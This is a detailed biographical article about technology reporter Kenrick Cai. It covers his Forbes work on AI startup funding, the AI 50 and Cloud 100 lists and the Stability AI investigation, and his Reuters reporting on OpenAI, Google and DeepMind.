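# Kenrick Cai: technology reporter at Forbes and Reuters

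## Education and work at Forbes, 2019 to 2024

Kenrick Cai is an American business journalist who covers technology companies, especially those working on artificial intelligence. From 2019 to 2024 he wrote about startups and their investors for the business magazine Forbes. In July 2024 he joined the news agency Reuters as a San Francisco correspondent covering Google, its parent company Alphabet, and AI.

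Most of the Forbes stories center on how young private companies raise money. A startup usually earns little at first and relies on venture capital, which is money that investors put in for a share of ownership. The company raises it in funding rounds, in which it sells new shares. The first sizeable round is usually called the "seed", followed by Series A, Series B and so on. Each round implies a valuation, or price for the whole company. If a fund pays $10 million for a tenth of the shares, the valuation is $100 million "post-money", which includes the $10 million just paid, or $90 million without it. The $100 million is ten times what the fund paid, not an offer for the whole company, and the fund's shares often carry better terms than the founders' shares. But private American companies seldom have to publish accounts, so the valuation may be the only figure that outsiders ever get, and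 reporters compete for it.

### From intern to senior reporter

Cai graduated from Duke University in June 2019 and went straight to Forbes as an intern, according to Media Survey's *Profile*, a short biography on a trade site for public relations people. No other source gives the month of graduation. The trade notices of Cai's career don't mention student journalism, an earlier internship or a field of study.

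After the internship, Cai became an assistant editor on the technology team, then spent nine months on the wealth team. Roush (2021), in *Forbes reporter Cai moves to the tech team*, announced Cai's return to technology on 18 October 2021, so the wealth posting would have started around January of that year. Cai returned as a senior reporter covering startups and venture capital, particularly in Silicon Valley and on the West Coast.

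That 2021 description of Cai's beat does not mention AI. *Cai departs Forbes for new opportunity* (Roush, 2024), which reported the departure on 20 June 2024, listed artificial intelligence first, ahead of startups and venture capital. ChatGPT came out between the two descriptions. In the same years, Cai investigated the image-generation company Stability AI and won an award from SABEW, the US association of business journalists. The Reuters memo reprinted on 15 July in *Reuters hires Cai to cover Google* (Roush, 2024) also mentions that Cai profiled entrepreneurs and billionaires and edited two annual lists, the AI 50 and the Cloud 100.

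### Editing the AI 50 and the Cloud 100

The AI 50 is Forbes's yearly list of promising private companies in artificial intelligence. Cai edited the sixth edition, published on 11 April 2024, with an operational lead and three reporters. Forbes produced it in partnership with the investment firms Sequoia and Meritech Capital.

Companies applied for the list themselves. According to Best of AI's summary, the 2024 call was open until 5 February to private companies anywhere in the world that were more than half independent. Forbes received about 1,900 submissions for the 50 places, more than double the previous year's count, according to its *The AI 50 2024* (2024). Applicants paid no fee. An algorithm scored the figures applicants supplied, such as revenue and valuation, and judging panels then assessed business promise and technical use of AI. Where a company withheld a figure, Forbes sometimes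 took one from the commercial databases PitchBook and Crunchbase.

Forbes (2026) describes the method more fully, but two years after Cai left, so some details may have changed. For the 2026 list, Forbes and its two partners also looked for companies that had not applied. Sequoia partner Konstantine Buhler's algorithm then cut the field to 70, using employee satisfaction scores, customer traction and finances. Judges from universities, technology firms and venture capital rated those companies, recusing themselves where they had a financial stake, and Forbes editors made the final choice.

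Sequoia's role in this is the obvious weak point. In 2024 it held stakes in eleven of the fifty listed companies, including OpenAI and Notion, and Forbes named the eleven below the list. This doesn't prove favouritism, since a large AI investor would be expected to hold stakes in many promising AI companies. But the recusal rule Forbes described in 2026 applies to the judges, and a Sequoia partner's algorithm makes the first cut before they see anything.

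In a 2024 Forbes video, Cai told Buhler that the magazine profiles one standout company from the list each year, and that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was that year's choice. Notion was new to the list but had existed since 2013. It had hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and, in Cai's view, had adopted AI faster than most established software companies. Sequoia's investment in Notion also came up in the video.

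The 2023 choice was Scale AI, which sells AI companies the labour of hundreds of thousands of people who label the data from which models learn. Cai had the sole byline on the profile of its founder, Alexandr Wang, published in the April–May issue as *Mobilizing AI's Infantry*. Cai (2023) described a $7.3 billion company ready to profit from the AI boom, but said a rival might do the same work "better or cheaper".

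The Cloud 100 works differently, because it ranks. It covers private companies that sell software and computing over the internet, and Forbes produces it with two investors in such companies: the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners and Salesforce Ventures, the venture arm of the software company Salesforce. Its creator was Alex Konrad, the Forbes senior editor whose own departure Roush (2025), in *Forbes senior editor Konrad departs after 12 years*, later reported. Nominations for the 2023 edition closed on 12 May, and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The Forbes Cloud 100 returns for 2023* (2023) named the heads of Snowflake, PagerDuty, Zoom and Twilio among the previous year's judges. The weights appear in a press release from one of the winners, Contentful's *Composable Content Platform enables digital teams to deliver impactful digital experiences* (2023):

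| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Market leadership, with the help of a panel of chief executives | 35% |
| Estimated valuation | 30% |
| Operating metrics | 20% |
| People and culture | 15% |

Valuation makes up nearly a third of the score, so a big funding round can raise a company's rank considerably. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from 73rd in 2023 to fifth in 2024. In a Forbes video (2024), Konrad said the ranking is based on revenue growth, headcount, "industry buzz" and rising valuations, all of which AI companies then had. Cai had published the call for the 2024 edition but left Forbes before it came out in August.

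The lists are also used for promotion. Contentful's release quotes Cai, as "the Forbes editor of the Cloud 100", congratulating the honorees, and the page for the 2024 AI 50 invited companies to use Forbes logos and quotes in their marketing. A place on either list means a company persuaded investors, executives and editors. The lists are not audits, and much of their data comes from the companies themselves.

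### What a funding story rests on

Editing lists put a reporter in contact with the companies and investors who know about funding rounds first. There is no record of how much of Cai's news came that way. His stories drew on roughly three kinds of sources. In some, founders talked, usually because they wanted the round known. In others, people with knowledge of a deal described it while the company stayed silent. A few relied on a document, typically a pitch deck, the slides a company shows to potential investors.

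A deck is good evidence of what a company told investors, but its figures for later years are forecasts by people who are selling shares, so they are poor evidence of what will happen. Anonymous sources can correctly report proposed terms that change a month later. Even a correct valuation doesn't show whether a company is profitable. A year after Cai's profile, Scale AI raised a billion dollars at a valuation of $13.8 billion, nearly double the earlier figure. Investors had paid that price for their shares, but that didn't prove the business was worth it. Weinberg, in *The Fuzzy Math Behind Scale AI’s Valuation*, judged the new number "almost certainly too high, whichever formula you use".

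### EvolutionaryScale

In August 2023, Cai and his Forbes colleague Iain Martin reported that the startup EvolutionaryScale had raised at least $40 million at a valuation of $200 million. Its founders came from a team at Meta that had trained a language model on proteins. Meta had disbanded the team that April. The model processes a protein's chain of amino acids much as a chatbot's model processes words, and it can predict the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. Drug developers are interested in this shape because it governs what the protein does.

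People familiar with the deal gave Forbes the valuation, and Forbes had obtained a pitch document with the company's plans, according to *Former Meta researchers established AI biotech startup EvolutionaryScale*, a rewrite of the Forbes story. Alexander Rives, who had led the Meta team, did not comment. Neither did Lux Capital, which led the round, or Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who also invested.

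If the $200 million was post-money, $40 million bought a fifth of the company; if it left out the new money, a sixth. Either way this was a high price for eight people without a product. The spending plan in the document makes it easier to understand:

| Year | Planned spending | Of which computing | Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $38 million | $16 million | 42% |
| Second | $161 million | $100 million | 62% |
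| Third | $278 million | $200 million | 72% |

The $40 million would barely have covered the first year. The three-year budget totals $477 million, about two thirds of it for computing, and the company warned investors that products and therapies could take a decade. Live Forever Club's *Betting big on AI for biology* (2023), a separate summary of the Forbes story, gives the same third-year total. It adds that Rives was only interim chief executive and might take up a faculty post at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard. The budget is more useful than the valuation for judging the company, because it implies that the founders would soon have to raise several times the $40 million.

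On 25 June 2024 EvolutionaryScale (2024) announced a seed round of more than $142 million, led by Friedman, Gross and Lux. Amazon and the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia also invested. The company described the $142 million as its seed funding since its founding in July 2023, so the $40 million was most likely the first part of it, with about $100 million following over the next ten months. The total was still less than the $199 million planned for the first two years.

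The announcement confirmed Forbes's reporting on the investors and where the money was going. It did not address the $200 million valuation, since the company published none then. Rives did confirm the reason for the size of the round, telling Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, that such models "require a great deal of compute to build and train". Goldman dated the end of the Meta team to August 2023, while the company, like Forbes, said the founders left in April. *EvolutionaryScale, backed by Amazon and Nvidia, raises $142M for protein-generating AI* (2024), Creative Collaboration's repost of a TechCrunch article, credited Forbes with obtaining the deck and used the deck's ten-year horizon to question when the company would make a profit.

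Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the physician Priscilla Chan, bought EvolutionaryScale. The price was undisclosed, so it can't be compared with the company's early valuation. Rives became the initiative's head of science, and the scientists whom Meta had let go were working for Zuckerberg again.

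### Imbue, Helsing and OpenAI's robots

Imbue's founders, Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht, cooperated with the story that Cai and Konrad wrote about the company in 2023. Imbue was building AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Konrad and Cai reported that it had raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation and had access to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They also traced the founders' connection with their backer, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, back to a San Francisco party nearly a decade earlier. The founders conceded that a product might be years away. When Imbue announced the round on 7 September, Bloomberg's *AI Startup Imbue Tops $1 Billion Valuation After Funding from Nvidia* (2023) gave the same amount, ten times what Imbue had raised before, and noted that Forbes had reported the round earlier.

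Helsing is a Munich company that makes AI software for European militaries. On 23 May 2024 Jeans, Martin and Cai (2024) reported in Forbes, citing unnamed sources, that it was in talks to raise at least $400 million at a valuation of around $4 billion, in a round led by the American investment firm General Catalyst. Seven weeks later Helsing announced that it had raised €450 million, about $488 million, with General Catalyst as lead investor. Bloomberg reported a valuation of €5 billion, about $5.4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Defense technology startup Helsing raises €450M at reported €5B valuation* (2024). Forbes was right about the lead investor and the minimum amount, but the valuation was about a third higher than it had reported. The sources may have been cautious, or investors may have bid the valuation up in June; it is unclear from the published reports. The law firm White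 & Case, which advised two of the investors, put the valuation in a later round at $18 billion.

By Cai's last months at Forbes, the beat extended well beyond funding. Cai wrote a feature on two rival "hacker houses" for people working on AI, both claiming the name "AGI House", and reported on a household-robot startup from Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving car company Cruise. Cai and Sarah Emerson, another Forbes reporter, also revealed that OpenAI was rebuilding its robotics team. OpenAI had given up trying to build a general-purpose robot in 2020. According to the summary on Cai's Forbes author page, it now planned to supply AI models to other companies that would build the robots.

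## The investigation of Stability AI and its founder

In June 2023, Cai and Iain Martin published an investigation in Forbes that accused Emad Mostaque, the founder and chief executive of the London startup Stability AI, of exaggerating his education, his company's achievements and its partnerships. Most companies in Cai's funding stories either helped with the reporting or kept quiet, but Mostaque posted a rebuttal that readers could compare with the article claim by claim. He resigned less than ten months later, and Cai and Martin were the first to report it.

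### A billion-dollar seed round

Stability AI was famous for Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a written description into a picture. Developers train such a program by adding random noise to images and teaching it to remove the noise. Eventually it can start from noise alone and produce a new image that fits a description. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did much the same. OpenAI kept its model private, but anyone could download Stable Diffusion and build on it. Stability unveiled Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and within three days more than a thousand people had joined its channel on the chat service Discord.

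Investors moved almost as fast. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) reconstructed the deal for Fortune in *Inside the $1 billion love affair*, using 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents. Coatue, a New York hedge fund, wrote to Mostaque about ten days after the launch, and within another ten days he told someone close to him that he had an offer. In September Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. The venture capital firm Lightspeed then joined, and the round closed on 19 September at $101 million and a valuation of $1 billion. Smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million just weeks before. According to PitchBook, the median startup raising seed money was worth about $12 million.

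XinReality's wiki article *Stability AI* cites a piece that Cai wrote for Forbes on 7 September 2022, which said the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $1 billion. The round closed twelve days later at a $1 billion valuation.

### Five disputed claims

The investigation appeared on 4 June 2023. Martin's post announcing it mentioned interviews with more than 30 people, and the two reporters also used pitch decks and internal documents. When a deck named a partner, they could ask that partner about it. On 5 June, the photography news site PetaPixel published *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), which put Forbes's findings next to Mostaque's answers.

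Mostaque said he had a bachelor's and a master's degree from Oxford. Forbes reported that he had no master's and was applying for the "Oxford MA", which the university grants to alumni without further coursework. Mostaque conceded this and wrote that he did "not technically have a BA or an MA" because he had skipped his graduation ceremony, but that he had paid £60 to receive both by post. This is the least serious of the claims, because the dispute is about a formality and what a listener would assume a master's degree involved.

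The origin of Stable Diffusion mattered much more, since the company's reputation rested on the model. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and Heidelberg University wrote the original program, called Latent Diffusion, and accepted Stability's offer of a supercomputer to help with it. According to Forbes, Mostaque's press releases after the launch left out this history. Björn Ommer, the professor who led the research, told Forbes that Stability "jumped on this wagon only later on". Mostaque replied that the company had repeatedly described itself in public as a collaborator on the first release, alongside the Munich group and the startup Runway.

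Mostaque disputed the charge of hiding the history, but not the history itself. Both sides may be right about the statements they had in mind, because a company can credit its partners in one place and omit them in another. They also seem to have been talking about different things, Ommer about who invented the method and Mostaque about the version released in August 2022. "Collaborator" is a fair word for a company that supplied the computing, but the press releases that Forbes described didn't use it.

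Midjourney is a separate company with a rival image generator. Forbes reported that Mostaque's decks placed Stability in Midjourney's "ecosystem" and claimed that Stability had "co-created" Midjourney and "organized" its user community. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said Mostaque had made a "very small" donation and nothing more. Mostaque replied that Stability had discussed co-creating Midjourney and other products in the summer of 2022 before changing course. He added that the decks had always called Midjourney an "independent organization". Discussing a joint product is not the same as creating one, so Mostaque gave up the co-creation claim in the first part of his reply. In the second part, he defended himself against the charge of misleading investors, and anyone who still has the decks could check what he said.

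The dispute over Amazon is harder to settle. Stability rented the chips for its models from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Forbes reported that Mostaque had spoken of an 80% discount, but a Stability spokesperson said there was no special deal. Three former employees told Forbes that AWS had threatened to cut off Stability's access to the chips over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. Mostaque answered that the two companies had a "strategic business alliance" and that AWS had built Stability a rare dedicated cluster of computers by August 2022. He admitted "some payment timing issues" and said Stability had resolved them by August. The parts of the rebuttal that PetaPixel quoted don't address the discount.

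Later reporting mostly supports the former employees' account of the debts. One former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that Stability cleared its backlog with Amazon only when Coatue and Lightspeed invested. Their deal closed in the second half of September. In 2023, after the rebuttal, Stability again left bills unpaid. Data Center Dynamics' *Stability AI defaulted on payments to AWS owed Google Cloud and CoreWeave* quotes an internal forecast from October 2023 that Forbes had seen. According to the forecast, Stability had underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay its $7 million August bill at the end of October.

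Mostaque's rebuttal left one point unanswered, according to PetaPixel. While pitching to investors, he had listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners. UNESCO told Forbes that its only association with Stability was a Covid-19 data initiative from the company's earliest days, long before Stable Diffusion. The other three had no record of a partnership. This is the best supported of the five findings because all four organisations answered and none had an obvious stake in the dispute.

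Mathews and Garfinkle later wrote that Mostaque had "vehemently denied" the allegations, which makes his replies sound firmer than they were. Bloomberg, like Forbes, had also heard about tall stories. Metz and Bergen (2024) recalled in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* that several people told Bloomberg in 2023 that Mostaque had claimed to be a former secret agent for the British government. He texted "I have returned to being a secret agent" when they asked him about his resignation.

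### The lawsuit and the investors

On 13 July 2023, Stability cofounder Cyrus Hodes filed a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco. In *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100*, Mollman (2023) reported the suit's main allegation, that Mostaque had convinced Hodes the company was essentially worthless and had bought his 15% stake for $100, in sales in October 2021 and May 2022. Stability called the suit "without merit".

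The figure of more than $500 million depends on the $4 billion valuation that Stability was then seeking but did not get. At the $1 billion valuation at which investors had invested, a 15% stake would have been worth $150 million, or less after dilution by the new shares. The suit came less than six weeks after the Forbes article, but it was about share sales before the big funding round, and Mollman's account does not connect it with Forbes's reporting.

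The article raised an awkward question about the investors' judgement. In *Stability AI Drama Spotlights VC Accountability*, published in The Information, Clark wondered whether Stability would be the "first spectacular flameout" of the AI boom. Some investors already had doubts. By the end of January 2023, Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability's board, had told the company it should hire a new chief executive, according to a person who spoke to Mathews and Garfinkle. Mostaque then tried and failed to raise another large round, at a valuation that Bloomberg put at about $4 billion. He disputes that valuation was formally discussed.

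By the autumn the argument was about money. Lightspeed told Stability's leaders that it was surprised by the company's cash position and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard before. Lightspeed's partner gave up his role as a board observer. Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October because the chipmaker Intel was investing in Stability and Coatue had a significant stake in Intel's rival AMD. Intel invested just under $50 million through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

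On 24 October Coatue sent a letter calling for Mostaque to step down and for the company to negotiate a sale. Bergen and Metz (2023) reported in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*, for Bloomberg, that Coatue blamed Mostaque's leadership for driving senior managers to leave and putting the company in a precarious financial position. Their account of the letter does not mention his degree or the pitch decks. Stability replied that Mostaque's leadership had been "instrumental" to its success and that it was not trying to sell itself. Coatue could not force him out or force a sale because Mostaque held a majority of the votes.

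The October forecast makes Coatue's alarm easy to understand. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*, Stability expected to spend $99 million on computing and $54 million on staff in 2023, against income of $11 million. Its cash had fallen below $4 million. Those costs come to nearly $13 million a month, whereas Bergen and Metz's sources put spending at roughly $8 million. The lower figure may leave out bills that Stability was not paying, though neither account includes this explanation.

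### The resignation

Three researchers who had developed the core Stable Diffusion model left Stability AI in March 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque Resigns Amid Chaos* (2024). VentureBeat's *Stability AI founder and CEO Emad Mostaque resigns* placed their exit in the same week as Mostaque's. Cai and Martin reported that Mostaque planned to resign, and the company confirmed his resignation in a blog post late on Friday 22 March. It was probably already Saturday in London, which would explain why some accounts give the 23rd.

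Stability AI announced that Mostaque had left his job and the board "to pursue decentralized AI". The board made Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, interim co-chief executives while it looked for a successor.

The announcement confirmed that Mostaque was leaving, but the reasons are less clear. He wrote on X that the decision was his own and that he remained the majority shareholder. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business" and that he had been thinking about leaving for about a month. *Instability at Stability AI*, which drew on Forbes, stressed the company's finances, its uncertain direction and falling confidence among investors and employees. These explanations are compatible, because investors could not vote Mostaque out, but his voting control did not help the company pay for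 computing or retain researchers.

There is some evidence that the June 2023 article may have contributed to Mostaque's resignation. People told Mathews and Garfinkle that relations between Mostaque and his investors changed almost immediately after it was published. One said Coatue had been looking to help Stability hire and to promote the company until a few days before publication. An investor recalled that Mostaque became more distant soon afterwards.

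But Viswanath had wanted a new chief executive more than four months before the article, and costs at fourteen times income would have worried any investor. Staff also had other reasons to leave. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the company's work on an audio model, left because he objected to its approach to copyright. Meanwhile, Midjourney kept improving its image generator, and Adobe and OpenAI released new ones. The article probably sped up a break that was already coming, and it may have made it harder to raise new money. How much it added to the other pressures is unknown.

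### The SABEW award

SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Awards* lists Cai and Martin as winners for *The AI Founder Taking Credit for Stable Diffusion's Success Has a History of Exaggeration*, the investigation of Mostaque. The Reuters memo that Roush reprinted mentions Cai's award "for the Technology category" but doesn't name the article. Cai and Martin won in the medium division, one of SABEW's three divisions for news organisations. The Guardian received an honorable mention in the same division for an investigation of how AI algorithms objectify women's bodies.

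SABEW announced the results on 14 March 2024 (Roush, 2024, *SABEW names Best in Business winners*). The contest drew 1,103 entries from 181 news organisations and had 147 recipients across all categories. Mostaque resigned eight days after the announcement, so his resignation did not influence the judges' decision to honour Forbes.

Their comments in SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Honorees* call Forbes's coverage of Stability "textbook journalism" and praise it for drawing attention to a "lack of investor due diligence". They refer to "stories", so the entry may have included more than the June article.

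This last point is debatable, because two people told Mathews and Garfinkle that the investors had more than a month for their checks. In that time they reviewed Stability's revenue and its Amazon contract, talked to customers, ran a background check on Mostaque and had their own data scientists reproduce the company's numbers. If that is right, the investors did examine the company, but either never asked the World Bank whether it was a partner or asked and invested anyway.

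## Covering Google and AI companies for Reuters

In July 2024, Kenneth Li, the global technology editor at Reuters, announced Cai's appointment as a technology correspondent. In a memo that Roush reprinted, Li defined the beat as Google, Alphabet and artificial intelligence. Cai joined the San Francisco office that week.

The new beat changed which facts were hard to get. Most of the startups Cai covered at Forbes were private, so their valuations were news. Alphabet is publicly traded, so anyone can look up its market value, and it publishes accounts every quarter. Outsiders know much less about its plans, such as whom it will sell computing power to or who will run its AI research. The beat also included private AI companies, above all OpenAI, whose valuations Cai continued to report.

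### How a news agency publishes

Forbes published its investigation of Stability AI as one long article, but a news agency works in shorter pieces. It sends subscribers a brief report soon after an announcement, then fuller versions as details and replies come in. Speed matters a great deal because many of its readers trade shares. The Baron's *New Reuters Product Monetises Forgotten Archives* (2026), a page of news about Reuters and its history, describes how the founder, Paul Julius Reuter, used pigeons to carry stock prices across a gap between telegraph lines. Reuters's lead over its rivals has since shrunk from hours or days to split seconds.

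Much of this work starts from material that every reporter gets, such as earnings, product launches and company memos. Reuters marks its scoops "Exclusive", and they often rely on unnamed "sources" or "people familiar with the matter". In a careful exclusive, the reporter states how many people made each claim, but this helps readers less than it seems to, because three people at one company may all be repeating the same internal schedule.

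Reuters subscribers may shorten a story, change its headline or drop the reporters' names. TechCentral's *OpenAI to launch web browser in direct challenge to Google Chrome* (2025) appeared under the byline "Agency Staff". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is launching its own AI-centric web browser very soon, per report* quoted the same Reuters story and credited it to Cai, Krystal Hu and Anna Tong. Reuters usually ends a story with a line naming the reporters, their cities and the editors, but reprints can omit that too. So Cai may have worked on a story even if a reprint doesn't say so, but a Reuters story about Google isn't necessarily Cai's.

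### The condition behind OpenAI's $150 billion valuation

In September 2024, OpenAI was raising $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. On 13 September, Hu and Cai (2024) were the first to report that the valuation would stand only if OpenAI changed its corporate structure and removed a cap on investors' profits (*Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say*).

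OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. CSET's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion but departures point to difficult transition* (2024) explains that in 2019 it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which the non-profit owned and oversaw. Investors in the subsidiary could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, which was 100 for the first investors. Someone who had invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds. It described the cap as a way to balance commercial aims with safety and sustainability "rather than focusing on pure profit-maximization".

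Even a limit of 100 times could matter to the new investors because they were joining late. In February, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had led a purchase of existing shares that valued OpenAI at $80 billion. Anyone paying nearly twice that price seven months later was betting on enormous future profits, and a cap could send the largest of those profits to the non-profit.

The $6.5 billion would come as convertible notes, the kind of loan that Intel had made to Stability AI. If OpenAI failed to restructure, it would have to renegotiate the $150 billion valuation at which the notes turned into shares, and the sources expected a lower one. This partly protected the investors against paying too much, since their money would buy about 4.3% of the company at $150 billion but 6.5% at, for example, $100 billion.

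OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the condition. Its spokesperson said the non-profit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist". The online broker XM published one version of the story marked "Update with details" and another that Hu and Cai had updated with OpenAI's statement. The article presented OpenAI's talks with lawyers about becoming a for-profit benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, as confirmation of earlier media reports.

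OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in the round, which closed on 2 October 2024. Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, gave the valuation as $157 billion. This exceeds Hu and Cai's figure of $150 billion by almost exactly the amount raised, so theirs was probably the valuation before the investment. Microsoft, Nvidia, Thrive and Khosla Ventures took part, as the story had said they would. Apple, which the story had also listed, dropped out before the round closed. According to press reports, OpenAI had two years to restructure before investors could ask for their money back.

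OpenAI finished restructuring in a little over a year. On 28 October 2025 it announced that its for-profit arm had become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on the excess profits for a stake of about 26%.

Another Reuters report by Hu and Cai, also from September 2024, proved less accurate. *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity* (2024), as republished by Cyprus Mail, cited sources who said that the non-profit would lose control of the business and keep a minority stake, and that chief executive Sam Altman would receive shares for the first time. The non-profit did get a minority stake. But in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control, and Altman received no shares in the October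 restructuring. The sources may well have described the plan correctly as of September 2024. The valuation story held up better because Hu and Cai reported what investors were demanding and warned that it was unclear whether the restructuring could happen.

### Google sells computing power to OpenAI

On 10 June 2025, Cai and Hu (2025) reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI taps Google in unprecedented cloud deal despite AI rivalry, sources say* that OpenAI would use Google's cloud service for some of its computing. The deal made Google a supplier to a competitor. ChatGPT had far more monthly users than Google's own chatbot, and analysts had predicted that ChatGPT could take part of Google's search business.

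The article noted that Google has a limited number of chips, so renting them out leaves fewer for its own products. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi had told analysts in April that Google already lacked the capacity to meet its cloud customers' demand. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to divide the supply between consumer products and business customers, which now included OpenAI. The month after the article appeared, OpenAI added Google to its published list of cloud suppliers, confirming the article's main claim.

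A day after the exclusive, Juby Babu in Mexico City and Cai in San Francisco covered a memo in which Pichai promoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of the research unit Google DeepMind, to chief AI architect. They added background from Google's developer conference in May, where the company had shown smart glasses and a $249.99-a-month AI subscription, and mentioned the previous day's exclusive.

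### A browser "in the coming weeks"

On 9 July 2025 Cai, Hu and Tong reported that OpenAI was close to releasing a web browser to compete with Google's Chrome. Three people familiar with the matter said the browser would launch "in the coming weeks", which 9to5Mac took to mean it could arrive before the end of July.

Chrome supports Google's advertising business, the source of most of its revenue, by leading people to Google's search engine and providing data about what they do online. If people asked ChatGPT and stayed in the chat window, they would visit fewer websites and search pages. Reuters reported in the exclusive that OpenAI had designed its browser to keep some interactions in a chat interface, and that the browser would give the company more direct access to user data.

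OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced the browser on 21 October, 104 days after the story.

| What Reuters reported in July | What OpenAI released in October |
|---|---|
| Launch within weeks | Launch after almost 15 weeks, at first only on Apple's macOS |
| Built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome | Built on Chromium |
| Some interactions stay in a chat interface | A ChatGPT sidebar, and a start page that accepts either a question or a web address |
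| AI agents can carry out tasks for the user | An "agent mode", as a preview for paying customers |

The reporters were right about the product but not the date, because nearly 15 weeks is too long to count as "the coming weeks". OpenAI may have postponed the launch, or the sources may have been too optimistic.

The story was right about user data, but users had to turn on the feature that let Atlas remember details from the sites they visited, and OpenAI said that by default it would not train its models on what they browsed. To encourage people to switch, OpenAI offered higher ChatGPT usage limits for seven days to anyone who made Atlas their default browser, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025) reported that Alphabet's shares were down 2.6% on the afternoon of the launch.

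OpenAI's challenge to Chrome was short-lived. On 9 July 2026, exactly a year after the exclusive, the company announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that its Atlas browser would stop working after 9 August. It directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

### Gemini 3 and Google's chips

Google launched Gemini 3, a new version of its main AI model, on 18 November 2025. Executives told reporters at a briefing that it led several popular rankings of model performance. Cai wrote that the model, which came 11 months after Gemini 2, "appears on paper" to keep Google at the front of the AI race. He also reported that investors had become less interested in test scores than in products that make money, and that Google was putting Gemini 3 into its search engine and other profitable products on the first day.

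A month later, Cai wrote an exclusive about Google's AI chips with Hu and Nellis. Reuters published it on 17 December as *Exclusive-Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* (2025), and another site ran it as *Google Challenges Nvidia by Adjusting Its TPUs to Meta's PyTorch*.

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Most AI developers write their programs with PyTorch, a free set of tools that came out of Meta. Nvidia has spent years making PyTorch run well on its chips, while Google's engineers mostly used a different set of tools. A customer who moved from Nvidia to TPUs might have to rewrite a lot of working code, and so might stay with Nvidia even if TPUs were cheaper. People familiar with the matter said Google was trying to remove that obstacle by making PyTorch run better on TPUs.

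Google had a new reason to make the change because in 2025 it began selling TPUs for use in customers' data centers, after previously offering them only through its own cloud. This makes the chip shortage in the June story look more serious, since Google now had to supply chips for Gemini and its search engine as well as for cloud customers such as Anthropic and outside data centers. That month Google also made Amin Vahdat head of AI infrastructure, reporting directly to Pichai.

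According to the credit lines, Hu reported from New York for the stories on OpenAI's valuation and its deal with Google, but from San Francisco for the one on chips. Stephen Nellis, the third reporter, was also in San Francisco. Li, who had announced Cai's appointment, was an editor on the valuation and chip stories.

### The change of leadership at Google DeepMind

On 5 August 2026 Cai reported that Demis Hassabis was giving up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind and would become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for around $650 million. Kavukcuoglu, whose promotion Babu and Cai had covered 14 months earlier, took over the daily work as senior vice president rather than chief executive.

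Four of Google's best-known engineers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a company for research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google invested in it and agreed to provide computing power. Dean and Vinyals had led the development of Gemini with Noam Shazeer, who had already left for OpenAI in June. Google had spent billions to bring Shazeer and his researchers over from his startup, and he stayed for less than two years. The week of Shazeer's move, the Nobel laureate John Jumper had also said he would join Anthropic.

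The announcement was official, so Cai could rely on memos from Hassabis and Pichai and on a Google spokesperson. Hassabis explained the move by saying that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, was close. Pichai said the new role would let him give it his full attention. Cai added, as the memos had not, that Google had planned to release the flagship version of its latest Gemini model in June and still hadn't, and that investors worried it was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Cai did not attribute the departures to the delay and wrote that Alphabet had not explained what led to the changes or why they came at the same time.

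Alphabet's shares fell 4% after the news, although Hassabis's memo had praised the progress of Google's models, including an unreleased upgrade called Gemini 4.

Cai's latest confirmed story is *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, which the stock exchange operator Euronext carried with Cai's byline. It shows Cai working for Reuters in San Francisco on 5 August 2026, a little over two years after the appointment.
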